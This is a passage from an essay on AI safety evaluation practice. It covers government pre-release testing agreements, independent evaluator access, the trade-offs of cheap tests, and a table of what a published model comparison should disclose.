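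In a March 2026 update, NIST listed agreements with leading developers that give government testers access to models before and after release, and waive the terms of service so that testers can try to break the safeguards. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, and that developers often supply models with reduced or no safeguards, which makes the tested system different from the one on sale. The agreements also provide for sharing results confidentially, so a government rerun may reassure officials without giving the public anything to examine.

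The objection to a small circle is that the developer decides who is in it. In September 2026, six large AI companies pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but the pledge is voluntary. NPR found that, without uniform rules, outside evaluators face an uneven balance of power and possible conflicts of interest. An evaluator who needs a company's permission has some reason to avoid displeasing it. Ordinary researchers lack the access and, in many cases, clear permission to send large numbers of harmful requests.

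Access could depend on the test. Anyone should be able to rerun a test that uses ordinary requests through the public product, and developers could make that possible by permitting it in their terms of service. Tests that use working attacks, or that run with the safeguards off, need vetted testers. But the developer shouldn't choose all of those testers, and they should be free to publish a score even when they can't publish the prompts.

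### The case for cheap, imperfect tests

Beyer and colleagues want much stricter testing, but they also give arguments against it. Small tests keep research affordable, and whole fields have made progress with flawed measures. If journals required every paper to use at least 1,000 requests and two judges, safety research might shrink to the few organisations that can pay for it.

The argument is convincing for early research, where mistakes are easy to correct. If a new defence looks good on 50 prompts and fails on the next 500, somebody loses a few weeks. But if a company relies on those 50 prompts to release a model or advertise it as safer, it may learn of the mistake only after people have been harmed.

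Flaws also affect some measures more than others, so a test can be good enough to support one claim but misleading for another. When the Princeton University researchers removed τ-bench tasks with known grading errors, nearly all the agents scored better at predicting their own failures. The faulty answer key had made confident, correct agents look overconfident.

Cost also doesn't justify reporting little about a test. Running 10,000 more prompts is expensive, but writing down the model version, system prompt and number of attempts takes minutes. The International Network leaves open which steps an evaluator with little money should put first. Disclosure is a good candidate, because it lets a better-funded team extend a small test without starting again.

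### The least a comparison must disclose

The table lists what an outside researcher would need to rerun a published comparison of two models. "Agreed" means that at least two of the guidance documents ask for the item and none of the comments quoted above objects to it.

| Item | Status |
|---|---|
| The claim, and the definition of harm behind it | Agreed |
| Exact model versions, and the provider or product that served them | Agreed |
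| System prompt, temperature, reasoning setting, output limit, tools and safeguards | Agreed |
| Dates of the test, and any date in the rendered input | Undisputed, but easy to forget |
| Number of attempts and turns, and the rule for combining them | Agreed |
| The judge, its version and instructions, and how it did against human graders | Agreed |
| Uncertainty | Agreed, though methods differ |
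| Version of the test and its software | Agreed |
| Who ran the test, and their ties to the developers | Agreed |
| A plan written beforehand | Good practice, but no agreement that it must be public |
| Results for each request | Encouraged in the NIST draft |
| The requests themselves | Contested because of contamination |
| Attack prompts and full transcripts | Contested because of misuse |
| Permission and access to run the same models | Contested |

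Whether anyone can *reproduce* a score depends on the contested items. With only the agreed ones, an outside researcher can still attempt a replication by writing new requests about the same kind of harm, testing the same two models while they remain available, and seeing whether the gap is similar. That may even be the better check. But if the gap is different, the researcher can't tell whether the original team made a mistake or the two tests just used different requests. Finding out requires the original requests and replies, so testers should at least store them and name an independent body that can see them.
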